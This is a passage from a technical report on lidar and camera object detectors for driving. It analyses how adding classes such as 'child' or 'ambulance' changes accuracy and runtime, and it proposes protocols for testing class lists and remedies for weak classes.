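| Bus | 72.9 | 70.8 | −2.1 | 72.7 | 55.7 | −17.0 |
| Trailer | 42.0 | 40.2 | −1.8 | 45.1 | 28.9 | −16.2 |
| Construction vehicle | 25.7 | 24.5 | −1.2 | 26.3 | 19.7 | −6.6 |
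| Motorcycle | 65.9 | 62.8 | −3.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | −15.8 |
| Bicycle | 53.6 | 48.5 | −5.1 | 47.9 | 33.6 | −14.3 |
| Traffic cone | 74.3 | 72.7 | −1.6 | 74.0 | 60.1 | −13.9 |
| Barrier | 70.8 | 72.4 | +1.6 | 70.7 | 62.0 | −8.7 |
| **Mean of the nine** | **62.1** | **60.3** | **−1.8** | **61.4** | **49.0** | **−12.4** |
| **Published mAP, all classes** | **64.8** | **39.2** | **−25.6** | **64.0** | **31.2** | **−32.8** |

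With a single head, mAP fell by 25.6 points, but the nine unchanged classes lost only 1.8 points on average. Most of the fall comes from averaging in harder classes. The nine labels that appear only in the longer list have a mean AP of 18.0. If the unchanged classes had lost nothing, mAP would still have dropped to

(9 × 62.1 + 9 × 18.0) ÷ 18 = 40.1

Harder classes therefore account for 24.7 points of the fall, and lower accuracy on the old classes accounts for 0.9.

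The average loss of 1.8 points is small but probably real. Ma and colleagues put the random variation between training runs at less than 1% of the score, or about 0.6 points here. The difference between two runs varies more, by up to 0.9 points (√2 × 0.6), so the loss is about twice what chance would typically produce. The 1-point loss for cars could easily be due to chance.

Bicycles lost 5.1 points and motorcycles 3.1, the largest losses among the nine classes. Riders of both are vulnerable road users, so the average alone isn't enough to justify the longer class list. The new "personal mobility" class may be one reason for the losses, because scooters can look like bicycles in lidar data, but the experiment doesn't test this.

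### Why did grouped heads do so much worse?

The same nine classes lost 12.4 points with grouped heads. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to poor grouping. Their seven-head version put all five added classes in one group, although these objects have little in common in size or shape.

Poor grouping can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because eight of the nine classes kept the same group with both lists. Cars and barriers each had their own head, trucks shared a head with construction vehicles, buses with trailers, and motorcycles with bicycles. Only the traffic cones' group changed, when four pedestrian classes replaced one. Yet the other eight classes lost 12.3 points on average, almost as much as traffic cones did. The added classes probably lowered their accuracy through the backbone, which all the heads share, unless the training runs differed in some other way.

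Head size also matters when comparing these results. The original design has six heads with 64 filters each, 384 in total, and seven heads of the same size would have 448. For the single head, Ma and colleagues rounded 384 up to the next power of two, 512. They appear to have used 512 filters for both class lists, so a change in head size probably didn't cause the 1.8-point loss.

The two designs differ in more than their grouping. The single head can use all 512 filters to detect a bicycle, while the head for the bicycle's group has only 64. The grouped version also applies NMS across the classes in each group, while the single-head version applies it within each class. The 8-point difference in mAP between the designs with 18 classes (39.2 against 31.2) therefore combines the effects of the grouping, the number of filters and the change in NMS.

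### How one class can take accuracy from another

Models can confuse classes that look alike. *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (2026) isolates this effect by giving the same objects finer and finer labels. The models received the outline of each car, so they only had to classify it. Their agreement with the true labels was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAM 3, a general segmentation model, scored 0.481 when naming the body type and 0.063 when naming the exact car model. The score of a classifier trained on 20 images of each car model fell from 0.608 to 0.269. The scale corrects for guessing, so the scores didn't fall merely because there were more labels to choose from.

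Even when the class list stays the same, one class can gain accuracy while similar-looking classes lose it. In *Hard-Region Supervision* (2026), adding another model to a segmentation system with 28 classes of street object raised the pixel IoU for trucks by 11.4 points. But recall fell by 3.6 points for buses and 16.1 points for "other large vehicle". The researchers suspect that the system now labels some pixels from both classes as "truck". A similar shift could occur when a team adds "ambulance" to a class list that already includes "van".

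Splitting a class also leaves fewer training examples for each label. When nuScenes "pedestrian" becomes four classes, "child" gets less than 1% of the boxes. *Multi-growth stage plant recognition* (2023) trained YOLO models to find a weed at different stages of growth, with the same plants divided into one, three or eight classes. More classes lowered every accuracy measure. The method of dividing the plants made a difference only with eight classes, where dividing them by their size in the image worked better overall than dividing them by hand. A boundary that is visible in the image is easier to learn, so "child" and "adult" may be hard to tell apart, because their apparent height depends on distance.

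Common classes can dominate training. A network learns by reducing its loss, the sum of its errors over the training examples. Each example produces a gradient, the direction to change the network's weights to reduce the error on that example. nuScenes has about 100 "adult" boxes for every "child" box, so if all boxes are weighted equally, adults have far more influence on the shared layers. This improves detection of children if both classes need the same changes to the weights, and worsens it if the changes conflict.

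*Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* (2026) measured how much the gradients of pairs of classes conflicted in a six-class network, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The average was −0.077 (standard deviation 0.331), so conflicts were only slightly more common than agreement. Among pairs of one common and one rare class, the six with the strongest conflict averaged −0.236. Resampling the training data or changing the loss weights can shift this balance.

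A small network may also run out of capacity, because all classes share its filters. *Object detection characteristics in a learning factory environment using YOLOv8* (2025) compared the smallest and largest YOLOv8 models on factory workpieces. The large model did worse in evaluation than the small one when each learned only one class, but better when they learned 15 classes together. This fits the idea that longer class lists need larger networks, though even the small model reached an mAP of about 0.95. Factory workpieces are much easier to detect than objects in street scenes, so a small network in a car could reach its limit with fewer classes.

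NMS across classes can delete correct boxes. Suppose a child is holding an adult's hand, and the detector returns an "adult" box with a score of 0.85 and an overlapping "child" box with a score of 0.40. If NMS runs across both classes, it removes the "child" box. Ma and colleagues note that rare classes tend to have lower scores, so common objects are likely to suppress rare ones. NMS within each class avoids this but can leave duplicate labels.

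In *R-FCN-3000 at 30fps*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy falls on average when NMS is applied across similar classes. Their detector recognises 3,000 types of everyday object and processes 30 images a second. In a 1,000-class version, applying NMS to 20 groups of similar classes instead of to each class separately lowered mAP from 36.0 to 35.6. The 0.4-point loss is small, but it is an average over 194 test classes, and a single class could have lost much more.

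### What classes gain from each other

Adding classes can help a network recognise other classes because they share layers. Features learned from truck wheels can help it recognise buses, and training on many kinds of labelled object can help it distinguish objects from the background.

Singh and colleagues found that training a detector on more classes made it better at finding objects of unfamiliar types. One part of their detector estimates whether a region contains any object, and another part names the object. They trained the object-finding part with and without 20 classes, then tested both versions on those classes. With 174 other classes in training, the version trained without the 20 scored 9.7 points lower. With 3,110 other classes, it scored only 0.3 points lower (30.7 against 31.0).

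The number of training images also rose, from about 88,000 to 925,000, so the extra data may account for part of the gain. But accuracy on familiar classes fell. On a fixed set of 194 test classes, mAP dropped by about 2 points when the list grew from 200 to 500 classes but by only 0.3 points when it grew from 1,000 to 2,000, so the number of classes alone is a poor predictor of the loss.

Rare classes may add little to the features that all classes share. *Factors in Finetuning Deep Model for object detection* (2016) trained a network on part of a 200-class list and used its features to recognise all 200. Training on 50 classes gave an mAP of at most 37.9%, while training on the 150 most common gave 40.1%, and adding the 50 rarest raised that by only 0.2 points. A common class such as "truck" is therefore more likely to improve accuracy on the other classes than a rare one such as "ambulance".

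Extra labels can help when they describe the same objects. Ma and colleagues trained CenterPoint to give each object broad labels as well as a fine one, so a stroller was also labeled a "pedestrian" and an "object". This raised the number of outputs from 18 to 22, yet AP rose from 88.1 to 88.6 for cars, from 48.5 to 50.2 for bicycles and from 4.3 to 8.7 for strollers. The network scores each label separately, so "vehicle" doesn't compete with "car". The result suggests that competition between labels lowers accuracy more than adding outputs does.

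### Controlled tests on driving data

In *CL3DOD*, Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained one lidar detector on class lists of different lengths. On nuScenes, they started with cars, trailers and construction vehicles, then added buses, trucks and pedestrians, and then the remaining four classes of the standard benchmark. The table shows the mAP of the first two groups when the detector learned all the listed classes together.

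| Classes in training | Car, trailer, construction vehicle | Bus, truck, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46.3 | not included |
| 6 | 50.1 | 69.8 |
| 10 | 50.5 | 71.7 |

Both groups improved as the class list grew. One plausible reason is that trailers and construction vehicles are easy to confuse with trucks. Without a "truck" label, every truck counts as background, and the network is not directly trained to tell trucks from the other two. The result is evidence of shared learning only if the runs had equal training budgets, since a longer run could produce the same gain.

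On KITTI, adding classes had a neutral or negative effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues added vans and trucks to cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The average score for the original three classes fell from 79.0 to 76.5 on "easy" objects and by 0.5 points on "moderate" ones, and rose by 0.1 on "hard" ones. Cars may account for the loss because vans resemble them, but the averages don't show which classes lost accuracy.

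The results may be mixed because the effect depends on which classes a team adds. Going from three to ten classes on nuScenes mostly added classes with many examples. Going from ten to 18 added rare classes and split "pedestrian" into groups that look alike. The detectors also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) measured how adding a catch-all class affects accuracy on existing classes. The study used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street scenes from nuImages, then trained detectors with one added class, "anomaly". In one detector, the mAP of the seven existing classes fell from 40.8 to 38.8. The drop was 3.5 points for bicycles, 3.2 for trailers, 2.4 for motorcycles, and about 1 point each for cars and pedestrians.

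Part of this loss comes from missing examples. The generator sometimes painted over real objects, which removed their labels from the training data. It never replaced buses, and they lost only 0.7 points although they are rare. The researchers also varied the share of altered images while keeping the total at 10,702. With a quarter of the images altered, the mAP of existing classes was only slightly lower than for a detector without the catch-all anomaly class (40.0 compared with 40.4), and AP for unfamiliar obstacles on one test set rose from 12.0 to 46.4.

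*The effect of grouping classes into hierarchical structures for object detection* (del Castilho, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests whether merging classes that call for the same response improves accuracy. Del Castilho trained one Faster R-CNN on dashcam images to detect five classes: green, yellow and red traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists. A second learned only two classes, "driving" (green and yellow lights) and "stopping" (red lights, pedestrians and cyclists). Both had the same images, settings and training time.

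Before scoring, del Castilho converted the five-class predictions into the two merged classes, so that both detectors were scored on the same classes. The two detectors were almost equally accurate, both after 5,000 training steps and after 25,000. On everyday photographs, with pairs such as "cat or dog", the detector trained on merged classes did better. This supports the idea that merging helps most when the merged classes look alike. The thesis reports only single runs. It also measures only whether the predicted class was right, so the effect on missed objects is unknown.

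### Adding a class to a finished detector

All these comparisons use new detectors trained on the whole list of classes. A team may instead prefer to keep its existing detector and train it further on images where only the new classes have labels. Khan and colleagues show that this can work badly. The table gives their results when the nuScenes list grew from three classes to six.

| Method | mAP, old classes | mAP, new classes |
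|---|---|---|
| Train on all six together | 50.1 | 69.8 |
| Continue training with new labels only | 8.2 | 58.5 |
| Freeze the old network and add new outputs | 46.1 | 22.0 |
| CL3DOD | 45.9 | 68.8 |

Training the network further with labels for only the new classes reduced its accuracy on the old classes from 46.3 to 8.2. The new images still contained cars, but nobody had labelled them, so the network learned to treat cars as background. After another round of training with the last four classes, accuracy on both earlier groups was zero.

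Freezing the old network protects what it has learned, but detecting the new classes then relies on features the network learned for other objects. CL3DOD uses the old detector to label old classes in the new images, then trains on both sets of labels. This worked well on nuScenes but less well on KITTI, where the "easy" score of the old classes fell from 79.0 to 66.2.

A team that adds "ambulance" should label the existing classes in every new image and retrain on the full list of classes. If that costs too much, the old detector can supply draft labels, but any child it misses will be treated as background in training, so people should check the safety-relevant classes by hand.

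### A protocol for comparing two class lists

1. Label a fixed set of test images with the longer class list.
2. Train one detector on each list. Use the same images, starting weights, image size and number of training steps, and make sure that every listed class has complete labels.
3. Keep the head size constant to measure the effect of the classes alone. If the final product will have a larger head, test that version separately.
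4. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds per list. A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the images.
5. Compare AP only for classes that both lists share. Choose each detector's confidence thresholds on validation images, then compare recall and precision at those thresholds too.
6. If the longer list splits a class, convert the predictions back to the old label, remove duplicate boxes and score the merged class. "Adult" and "child" boxes, for example, both become "pedestrian".
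7. Report the new classes in a separate table.

*Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), a study of underwater detection, follows several of these rules in its classification experiments. The researchers kept the network, settings and test set the same and averaged three runs with different seeds.

Repeated runs matter because the AP of a single class can vary a lot between seeds. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) found differences of up to 0.24, or 24 points on the scale used for nuScenes. Its test set was small, and a larger one should give steadier results.

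Suppose a team trains three detectors on each list and gets these APs for "bicycle":

| Class list | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 53.1 | 53.9 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Long | 51.0 | 52.6 | 51.5 | 51.7 |

The average loss is 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.4. A single pair of runs could have shown a loss of 0.5 points (53.1 against 52.6) or 2.9 points (53.9 against 51.0). Three runs still leave a wide interval, so a team that needs to detect a loss of 1 point should plan for more runs.

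The repeats must be separate training runs. *Real-Time On-the-Go Annotation Framework Using YOLO for Automated Dataset Generation* (2025) compared YOLO models trained with one class and with several. It reports significantly better F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) for one class with YOLOv5, and significantly better recall for several classes with YOLOv12. The YOLOv5 test result is consistent with about 100 measurements per model, and the researchers tracked each model over 100 epochs (passes through the training data), so the test seems to count the epochs of one run as independent repeats. Results from successive epochs are closely related, so the true uncertainty is much larger than the test indicates.

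Training with more seeds can't make up for a test set with too few objects, because every detector is tested on the same ones. The team should also recalculate the difference in accuracy on many random samples of the test scenes, keeping all the frames of a scene together.

If the shared classes do lose accuracy, the pattern of losses can point to the cause:

| Possible cause | What the results would look like | How to check |
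|---|---|---|
| Look-alike classes | Losses mainly in classes that resemble a new one | Compare the confusion matrices of the two detectors |
| Examples split between labels | The merged class keeps its score, but its new subclasses are weak | Add examples of the weak subclass and retrain |
| Common classes dominate | Rare classes lose more than common ones | Change the balance between classes in training |
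| Limited capacity | Most classes lose some accuracy | Retrain both lists with a larger backbone and see whether the gap shrinks |
| NMS across classes | More misses where objects of different classes overlap | Apply NMS within each class and score again |

The NMS check should come first because it needs no retraining. A longer training run is also worth trying, since a detector with more classes may need more steps to reach its best accuracy. The detector with fewer classes should get the same extra steps, or the comparison will favour the one with more classes.

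## Measuring what added classes do to runtime

A detector with more classes also has to run fast enough on the car's computer. The time each added class takes depends mainly on the detection head. Going from 10 to 18 classes adds almost no computation in a current one-stage detector. It adds much more in some older designs, and using a separate network for the new classes can double the total computation. The steps after the network, such as NMS, can also slow down, especially on a small chip.

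### Ten, 18 and 80 classes in a one-stage head

The 8,400 positions in YOLO26 come from three grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells. Each position has four box numbers and C class scores, so the output contains 8,400 × (4 + C) numbers.

Ultralytics, which develops YOLO26, publishes the code for this head. The last layer has one filter per class, a set of weights that turns the features at a position into a score. Assuming the smallest model has 64 features per position, each class requires 8,400 × 64 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 1.1 million operations per image.

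| Classes | Numbers per image | Size at 16 bits each | Operations in the last class layer | Share of 5.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 117,600 | 0.24 MB | 11 million | 0.2% |
| 18 | 184,800 | 0.37 MB | 19 million | 0.4% |
| 80 | 705,600 | 1.41 MB | 108 million | 2.1% |

The total of 5.2 billion operations is Jocher and colleagues' figure for YOLO11n, the smallest model of the previous generation, fitted with the simpler box layers that YOLO26 uses.

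Going from 10 to 18 classes adds 8.6 million operations, or 0.17% of that total. The smallest YOLO26 model takes 1.7 ms per image on an Nvidia T4, a data-centre card. If running time rose in proportion to operations, the eight extra classes would add about 0.003 ms, which is too little to notice.

Above 64 classes, each added class takes more computation, because the code then also widens the earlier class layers, up to a limit of 100 features. Going from 10 to 80 classes raises the computation in all the class layers from 0.19 to 0.35 billion operations, an increase of only about 3% of the total.

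These results assume layer widths of 64, 128 and 256 features for the three grids. One published figure supports these widths. Jocher and colleagues report that the simpler box layers save 1.3 billion operations, and the assumed widths give 1.27 billion. That change saves about 150 times as many operations as eight extra classes add.

Added classes can still slow the detector down indirectly. If the longer list lowers accuracy and the team responds with a larger backbone, the backbone will add far more time than the extra classes do. The largest YOLO26 model takes 11.8 ms on the T4, seven times as long as the smallest. Larger images also slow the detector. Doubling the width and height to 1,280 pixels gives 33,600 positions and about four times the work in most layers.

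A team can repeat this arithmetic for its own model in a few minutes. It should use the current code, because detection heads change between versions, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) already covers YOLO27.

### R-FCN and the cost of 49 filters per class

Other heads use more filters per class. Singh and colleagues list nine for RetinaNet, on each of its feature grids, and 49 for R-FCN, a two-stage detector. R-FCN divides each candidate region into 7 × 7 parts and has a separate filter for each part, so one filter might respond to the top of a child and another to the feet. Background counts as an extra class, so R-FCN uses 49 × (C + 1) filters for C classes.

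The table is based on 1,024 features per cell and a grid of 24 × 32 cells, which suits the 375 × 500 pixel images in the tests.

| Classes | Filters | Operations in the last class layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 539 | 0.85 billion |
| 18 | 931 | 1.5 billion |
| 80 | 3,969 | 6.2 billion |
| 3,000 | 147,049 | 231 billion |

Eight more classes add 0.62 billion operations here, about 70 times as many as they add in the small YOLO head. At 3,000 classes, the last layer alone uses more than 40 times as many operations as the whole small YOLO model.

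Singh and colleagues designed R-FCN-3000 in 2017 to avoid this growth. It uses 49 filters for each group of similar classes, then identifies the exact class with a layer that needs less computation. With a single group, the 49 filters only separate objects from background. They timed a 1,000-class version with different numbers of groups on an Nvidia P6000, a workstation graphics card.

| Groups | Time per image | mAP |
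|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 ms | 36.0 |
| 5 | 33 ms | 36.7 |
| 25 | 34 ms | 37.1 |
| 100 | 51 ms | 37.3 |
| 1,000 (one per class) | 231 ms | not trained |

The paper describes the version with 100 groups as 66% slower than the version with one, but the times in its table give 55%. With either figure, going from 25 groups to 100 isn't worth the slowdown, because it adds 17 ms and only 0.2 points of mAP.

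The time barely changed between one and 25 groups, although the number of filters rose from 98 to 1,274. A large graphics card calculates many filters at once, so the one used here probably had spare capacity. Beyond 25 groups, each added group took about 0.2 ms. At that rate, going from ten to 18 classes would add 1.6 ms, or less if the card still had spare capacity. A smaller chip would probably reach its limit sooner, so these times can't be assumed to hold in a car.

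### NMS and data transfer on small chips

The R-FCN-3000 tests also show how NMS time can grow with the class list. Running NMS separately for each of 1,000 classes took 10.1 ms on the P6000, about a third of the detector's total time, compared with 1 ms for 20 groups of similar classes. The difference is roughly 0.01 ms per added class, so eight more classes would add less than 0.1 ms on that card.

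The number of boxes usually matters more than the number of classes. In the worst case, NMS compares every box with every other box of the same class, so 300 "pedestrian" boxes need up to 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 comparisons. Now suppose the team splits "pedestrian" into "adult" and "child":

- If half the boxes get each label, the two classes need up to 22,350 comparisons together, half as many as before.
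- If every box passes the threshold under both labels, they need up to 89,700, twice as many.

A split can therefore make NMS faster or slower, depending on how often the detector is unsure between the new classes.

How long NMS takes also depends heavily on the processor that runs it. In *A Systematic Assessment of Embedded Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Verucchi, Brilli and colleagues compared five detectors on an Nvidia Xavier AGX, an industrial PC and a Xilinx ZCU102, a board with a programmable chip. They lowered the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.05, which let many more boxes through. For one detector, MobileNetv2-SSDLite, the worst-case time for the steps after the network became three times as long on the PC and 65 times as long on the Xavier.

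These steps run one after another on the main processor, which is much faster in the PC. A graphics unit speeds up the network but not the work left to the main processor. This matters for safety because a team may want a low threshold for "child" to miss fewer children. Setting a separate threshold for each class would allow this without also letting through thousands of weak "car" boxes.

On the ZCU102, preparing the image and processing the output took longer than running the network, even at a threshold of 0.3. One reason was that the main processor had to convert the raw class scores to values between 0 and 1, because the accelerator lacked the function or ran it slowly. The number of conversions grows in proportion to the number of classes. With 8,400 positions, ten classes require 84,000 conversions and 18 require 151,200.

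Detectors that score each class independently, as YOLO26 does, can skip most of these conversions. A final score of 0.3 corresponds to a raw score of about −0.85, so the software can discard every raw score below that value and convert only the rest.

Moving data between processors also takes time. For MobileNetv2-SSDLite, Verucchi and colleagues ran the score conversion on the main processor partly to avoid extra transfers. But the amount of data is small. With 18 classes and 72 images a second, the YOLO output is 27 MB a second, while the slower graphics unit on Nvidia's Drive PX2, an older car computer, can read about 50 GB a second from memory. The delay is more likely to come from one processor waiting for another, so the number of transfers probably matters more than eight extra scores per position.

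### Does removing NMS solve the problem?

YOLO26's default head outputs at most 300 boxes of 6 numbers each, or 1,800 numbers, however many classes there are. It still searches all the class scores to choose those boxes. In the Ultralytics code, it first picks the 300 positions with the highest scores, then the 300 highest class scores among them. One position can therefore appear twice, as "child" and as "adult", unless the team turns on a setting that allows only one class per position.

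Published estimates of the time saved by removing NMS vary. *SDD-YOLO* (2026), which describes a detector for small drones, estimates a 20% to 30% reduction in total latency on low-power chips. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the YOLO26 design, links the removal of NMS to a 43% speed gain on ordinary processors. But that figure comes from comparing the smallest YOLO26 model with YOLO11n, and the two also differ in their box layers, so it can't show how much of the gain came from removing NMS.

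Some chips can't run the step that selects the 300 best boxes. Jocher and colleagues note that for those chips, the export software automatically switches to the head that needs NMS. A team that chose YOLO26 for its steady latency should check which head the converted model contains.

### Detectors that take class names as input

Some detectors accept class names as text, so a user can add "ambulance" without retraining. YOLOE-26, described by Jocher and colleagues, is a version of YOLO26 that works this way. A text encoder turns each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector produces an embedding for each position in the image and compares it with the embedding of every name:

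score = (position embedding · name embedding) × scale + offset

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A final function converts the score to a value between 0 and 1.

Each name therefore adds one comparison at every position. If an embedding has 512 numbers, each name adds 8.6 million operations per image, eight times as many as a class adds in the small YOLO head. Eighteen names would add 0.15 billion operations, about 3% of the small model's total.

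Computation rises quickly if the team uses several phrases for each class, such as "child", "kid" and "small boy". Five phrases for each of 18 classes make 90 names, which require 0.77 billion operations, or 15% of the total. Averaging each class's five embeddings in advance brings the number of embeddings back to 18, although the team would need to check the effect on accuracy.

The text encoder doesn't have to run in the car if the class list is fixed. The team can calculate the embeddings once and store them. The stored embeddings then act like the filters of an ordinary last layer.

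Other prompted detectors use the text earlier in the network. According to Jocher and colleagues, Grounding DINO closely combines text and image features, and YOLO-World feeds text embeddings into the layers before the head. A longer list of class names may add computation in all of those layers unless the software can fold the names into fixed weights.

Runtime would grow fastest in a model that accepts only one class name at a time. Suppose it needs 30 ms to process the image and 5 ms for each name. Ten names would then take 80 ms and 18 would take 120 ms, which exceeds the 100 ms target before tracking and planning start. Such a model is better suited to finding and labelling training images, where speed matters less.

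### One more output, one more head or one more network

A team can add a class to the existing head, give it its own head on the same backbone, or train a separate network for it. The table shows the estimated added computation for one class in the small YOLO model, using the same layer widths as before.

| Method | Added operations | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| One more output in the existing head | 1.1 million | 0.02% |
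| New class layers on the same backbone | 0.18 billion | 3.5% |
| New class and box layers on the same backbone | 0.43 billion | 8% |
| A second network of the same size | 5.2 billion | 100% |

Adding a head takes far more computation than adding an output because a head has several layers of its own before the last one. A few extra heads may still be acceptable, but a head for each of 18 classes would more than double the model's computation. Ma and colleagues make the same point about lidar detectors. In their shared head, a new class needs only one more linear layer, while each head in the grouped design has several layers and many weights.

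The team can retrain a separate network without changing the main detector, and the network can use a different sensor. Late fusion works this way, and it improves accuracy on rare classes.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect on runtime using Nvidia A6000 workstation cards. They started with CenterPoint, the lidar detector, and added one of two camera detectors, DINO or Co-DINO. They also included CCF, a single network that uses both sensors, for comparison.

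| Setup | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint alone | 323 ms | 4.0 GB |
| With DINO, in sequence | 603 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With DINO, in parallel | 323 ms | 11.0 GB |
| With Co-DINO, in sequence | 683 ms | 8.5 GB |
| With Co-DINO, in parallel | 360 ms | 12.5 GB |
| CCF | 632 ms | 10.2 GB |

Running Co-DINO after CenterPoint adds 360 ms, for a total of 683 ms. Running them in parallel cuts the total to 360 ms but raises memory use from 8.5 to 12.5 GB. CCF, a single network, takes almost as long as the two detectors in sequence, so a single network isn't necessarily faster.

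The parallel times are probably too optimistic for a car. Each equals the time of the slower detector alone, so the two networks didn't slow each other down, which requires plenty of spare capacity or a second card. On one small chip they would compete for the same processor, and even the sequential version with Co-DINO needs more than the 8 GB of memory on an Orin NX. But Ma and colleagues say none of these detectors had been optimised for real-time use, so an optimised version could be much faster.

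### Measurements on embedded computers

Separate networks can run out of memory before they become too slow. The student team with the model car, for example, found that several networks would not fit in its graphics card's memory.

In *Re-thinking CNN Frameworks for Time-Sensitive Autonomous-Driving Applications*, Yang, Wang and colleagues measured both limits by running Tiny YOLOv2, a small camera detector, on one of the two identical computers in a Drive PX2. They compared the usual way of handling several cameras, which was to run a separate copy of the network for each, with a single shared copy whose later layers processed one image while its earlier layers started on the next.

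| Setup | Images per second | Latency | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, one image at a time | 28 | about 36 ms | 774 MB |
| One shared copy, assembly line | 63 | about 36 ms | 1,132 MB |
| Six separate copies | 53 | 114 ms | 4,644 MB |

The shared copy processed more images than the six separate copies, with less than a third of the latency and a quarter of the memory. No more than six separate copies would fit. They ran as different programs, and the GPU could run only one program at a time, so part of it stayed idle.

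The six copies were identical and each served one camera, so the study doesn't directly measure the effect of using a separate network for each class. Separate networks for children, vehicles and signs would face the same limits on memory and sharing, but each would also have to process every image. At 72 images a second, three networks would need a total of 216 runs a second.

Yang and colleagues also tried combining four camera images into one, which raised the speed to 250 images a second with a latency of 48 ms, but mAP on the 12 classes relevant to driving fell from 66.2 to 56.2, even after retraining. Each image shrank to a quarter of its area, so the loss is likely to be worst for small objects such as distant children. This makes shrinking the images a bad way to offset the time added by a "child" class, even though it saves far more time than shortening the class list would.

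A detector with few classes can still be slow on a weak chip. Shrestha (2026), in *A Controlled Benchmark of Edge AI Accelerators for Traffic Object Detection*, trained a seven-class detector and ran it on several low-cost boards. On a Khadas VIM3, whose accelerator is rated at 5 trillion operations a second, the detector processed 0.71 images a second. A Google Coral board rated at only 4 trillion was 4.2 times faster per image. A chip's rated speed is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many classes or networks it can handle.

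Converting a network for a small chip can also damage the class scores. On a fourth board, an AMD Kria KV260, mAP fell from 0.240 to 0.023. Shrestha traced the loss to the classification head, where the conversion rounded the numbers to 8-bit integers using one scale for each block of data. A team should measure every class's AP again on the converted network, because a test on a desktop computer would not reveal this failure.

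### How far the car travels

The table converts the delays measured above into distance at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m a second.

| Measurement | Latency | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| R-FCN-3000, 1 group | 33 ms | 0.5 m |
| R-FCN-3000, 100 groups | 51 ms | 0.7 m |
| Drive PX2, one shared network | 36 ms | 0.5 m |
| Drive PX2, six copies | 114 ms | 1.6 m |
| CenterPoint and Co-DINO, in parallel | 360 ms | 5.0 m |
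| CenterPoint and Co-DINO, in sequence | 683 ms | 9.5 m |

The studies used different hardware, so only rows from the same study are comparable. On the A6000, running the two detectors in sequence instead of in parallel adds enough time for the car to travel another 4.5 m, about its own length. Eight more classes in the small YOLO head add an estimated 0.003 ms, in which the car travels 0.04 mm.

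The frame rate also affects how far a car travels before it detects a hazard. The detector on the Audi model car runs at 7 frames a second, and at that rate a full-size car at 50 km/h moves 2 m between frames. If a child steps out just after the camera has taken a picture, the child first appears in the next picture, which the detector must then process. At 143 ms until the next picture and another 143 ms to process it, the car travels 4 m before the first detection is ready.

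The assembly-line method shortens only the first of these delays. On the Drive PX2, it cut the distance between processed images from 0.5 m to 0.2 m, but each image still took about 36 ms to process.

### Timing two class lists

A team can measure most of a longer class list's effect on runtime before labelling any data. The running time of the network's layers depends on their size and hardly at all on the values of the weights, so an untrained head with 18 outputs works as well for this test as a trained one. Singh and colleagues similarly timed the version with 1,000 groups, which they could not feasibly train.

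Timing the steps after the network requires realistic scores, because an untrained head may produce far too many boxes or none. The team should time these steps with a trained detector on recordings of crowded crossings, at the thresholds the car will use. Tests on a large graphics card can hide this part of the runtime, as *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* warns, so the team should run them on the car's own computer while tracking, planning and the other perception networks are active.

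The results should include the slowest frames as well as the average. Yang and colleagues left the slowest 5% out of their latency figures because their system could tolerate a few dropped frames. At 72 images a second, 5% is three to four images every second, and in a crowded scene the slow frames may be the ones with the most people in them. If the model with the longer class list misses the time limit only in those frames, the team should look at the threshold and NMS before removing a class.

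## Improving a weak class without harming the others

The right remedy depends on why the class is weak. More training images won't help much if the lidar returns only three points from a distant child, and a second sensor is an expensive fix if the detector already finds the child but scores the box just below the threshold.

| Fault | Sign in the test results | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
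| Too few examples | Low AP and few different individuals in the training data | Collect, repeat, paste or generate examples | More false alarms for the rare class |
| Common classes dominate the loss | Rare classes stay weak although they have a fair number of examples | Reweight the loss | Wrong labels gain influence too |
| Look-alike classes | Boxes in the right place with the wrong label | Train on several label levels | Gains may be small |
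| Poor sensor evidence | AP drops sharply with distance or few lidar points | Late fusion | Objects that only one sensor detects can be lost |
| Low scores | Many correct boxes just below the threshold | A separate threshold for the class | More false alarms |

One class can have several of these faults. Children in nuScenes, for example, are rare, look like adults and return few lidar points. The threshold is the easiest to check because changing it needs no retraining.

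### Too few examples

New recordings add children the network has never seen. A team can film near schools at the start and end of the day. It can also search old recordings by running its current detector with a very low score threshold for "child" and having people check the results. This search misses children the detector scores near zero, so annotators should also check random frames from the same places. Frames of ten different children help more than ten frames of one child, and the team should keep some locations for testing only.

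Resampling shows the network the existing rare examples more often. Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues (2026), in *GA-EIRFS*, calculate a repeat factor for each of the ten standard nuScenes classes:

repeat factor = exp(2 × q × (1 + G))

Here q rises as a class gets rarer, and G, between 0 and 1, is higher for classes that lidar captures poorly. A bicycle in the training data has 17 lidar points on average, against 240 for a trailer. The factors for a common and a rare class are:

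- car: exp(2 × 0.125 × 1.601) = 1.49
- bicycle: exp(2 × 0.473 × 1.823) = 5.61

Each frame gets the highest factor of any class in it, so training draws a frame with a bicycle 3.8 times as often as a frame with only cars. In one pair of CenterPoint runs, bicycle AP rose from 30.6 to 35.9. Over four pairs of runs with two detectors, mAP rose by 0.9 points on average, and AP for cars and pedestrians never fell. However, the starting bicycle AP of 30.6 was low compared with the 53.6 that CenterPoint scored in the ten-class test by Ma and colleagues. A better-trained detector might gain less.

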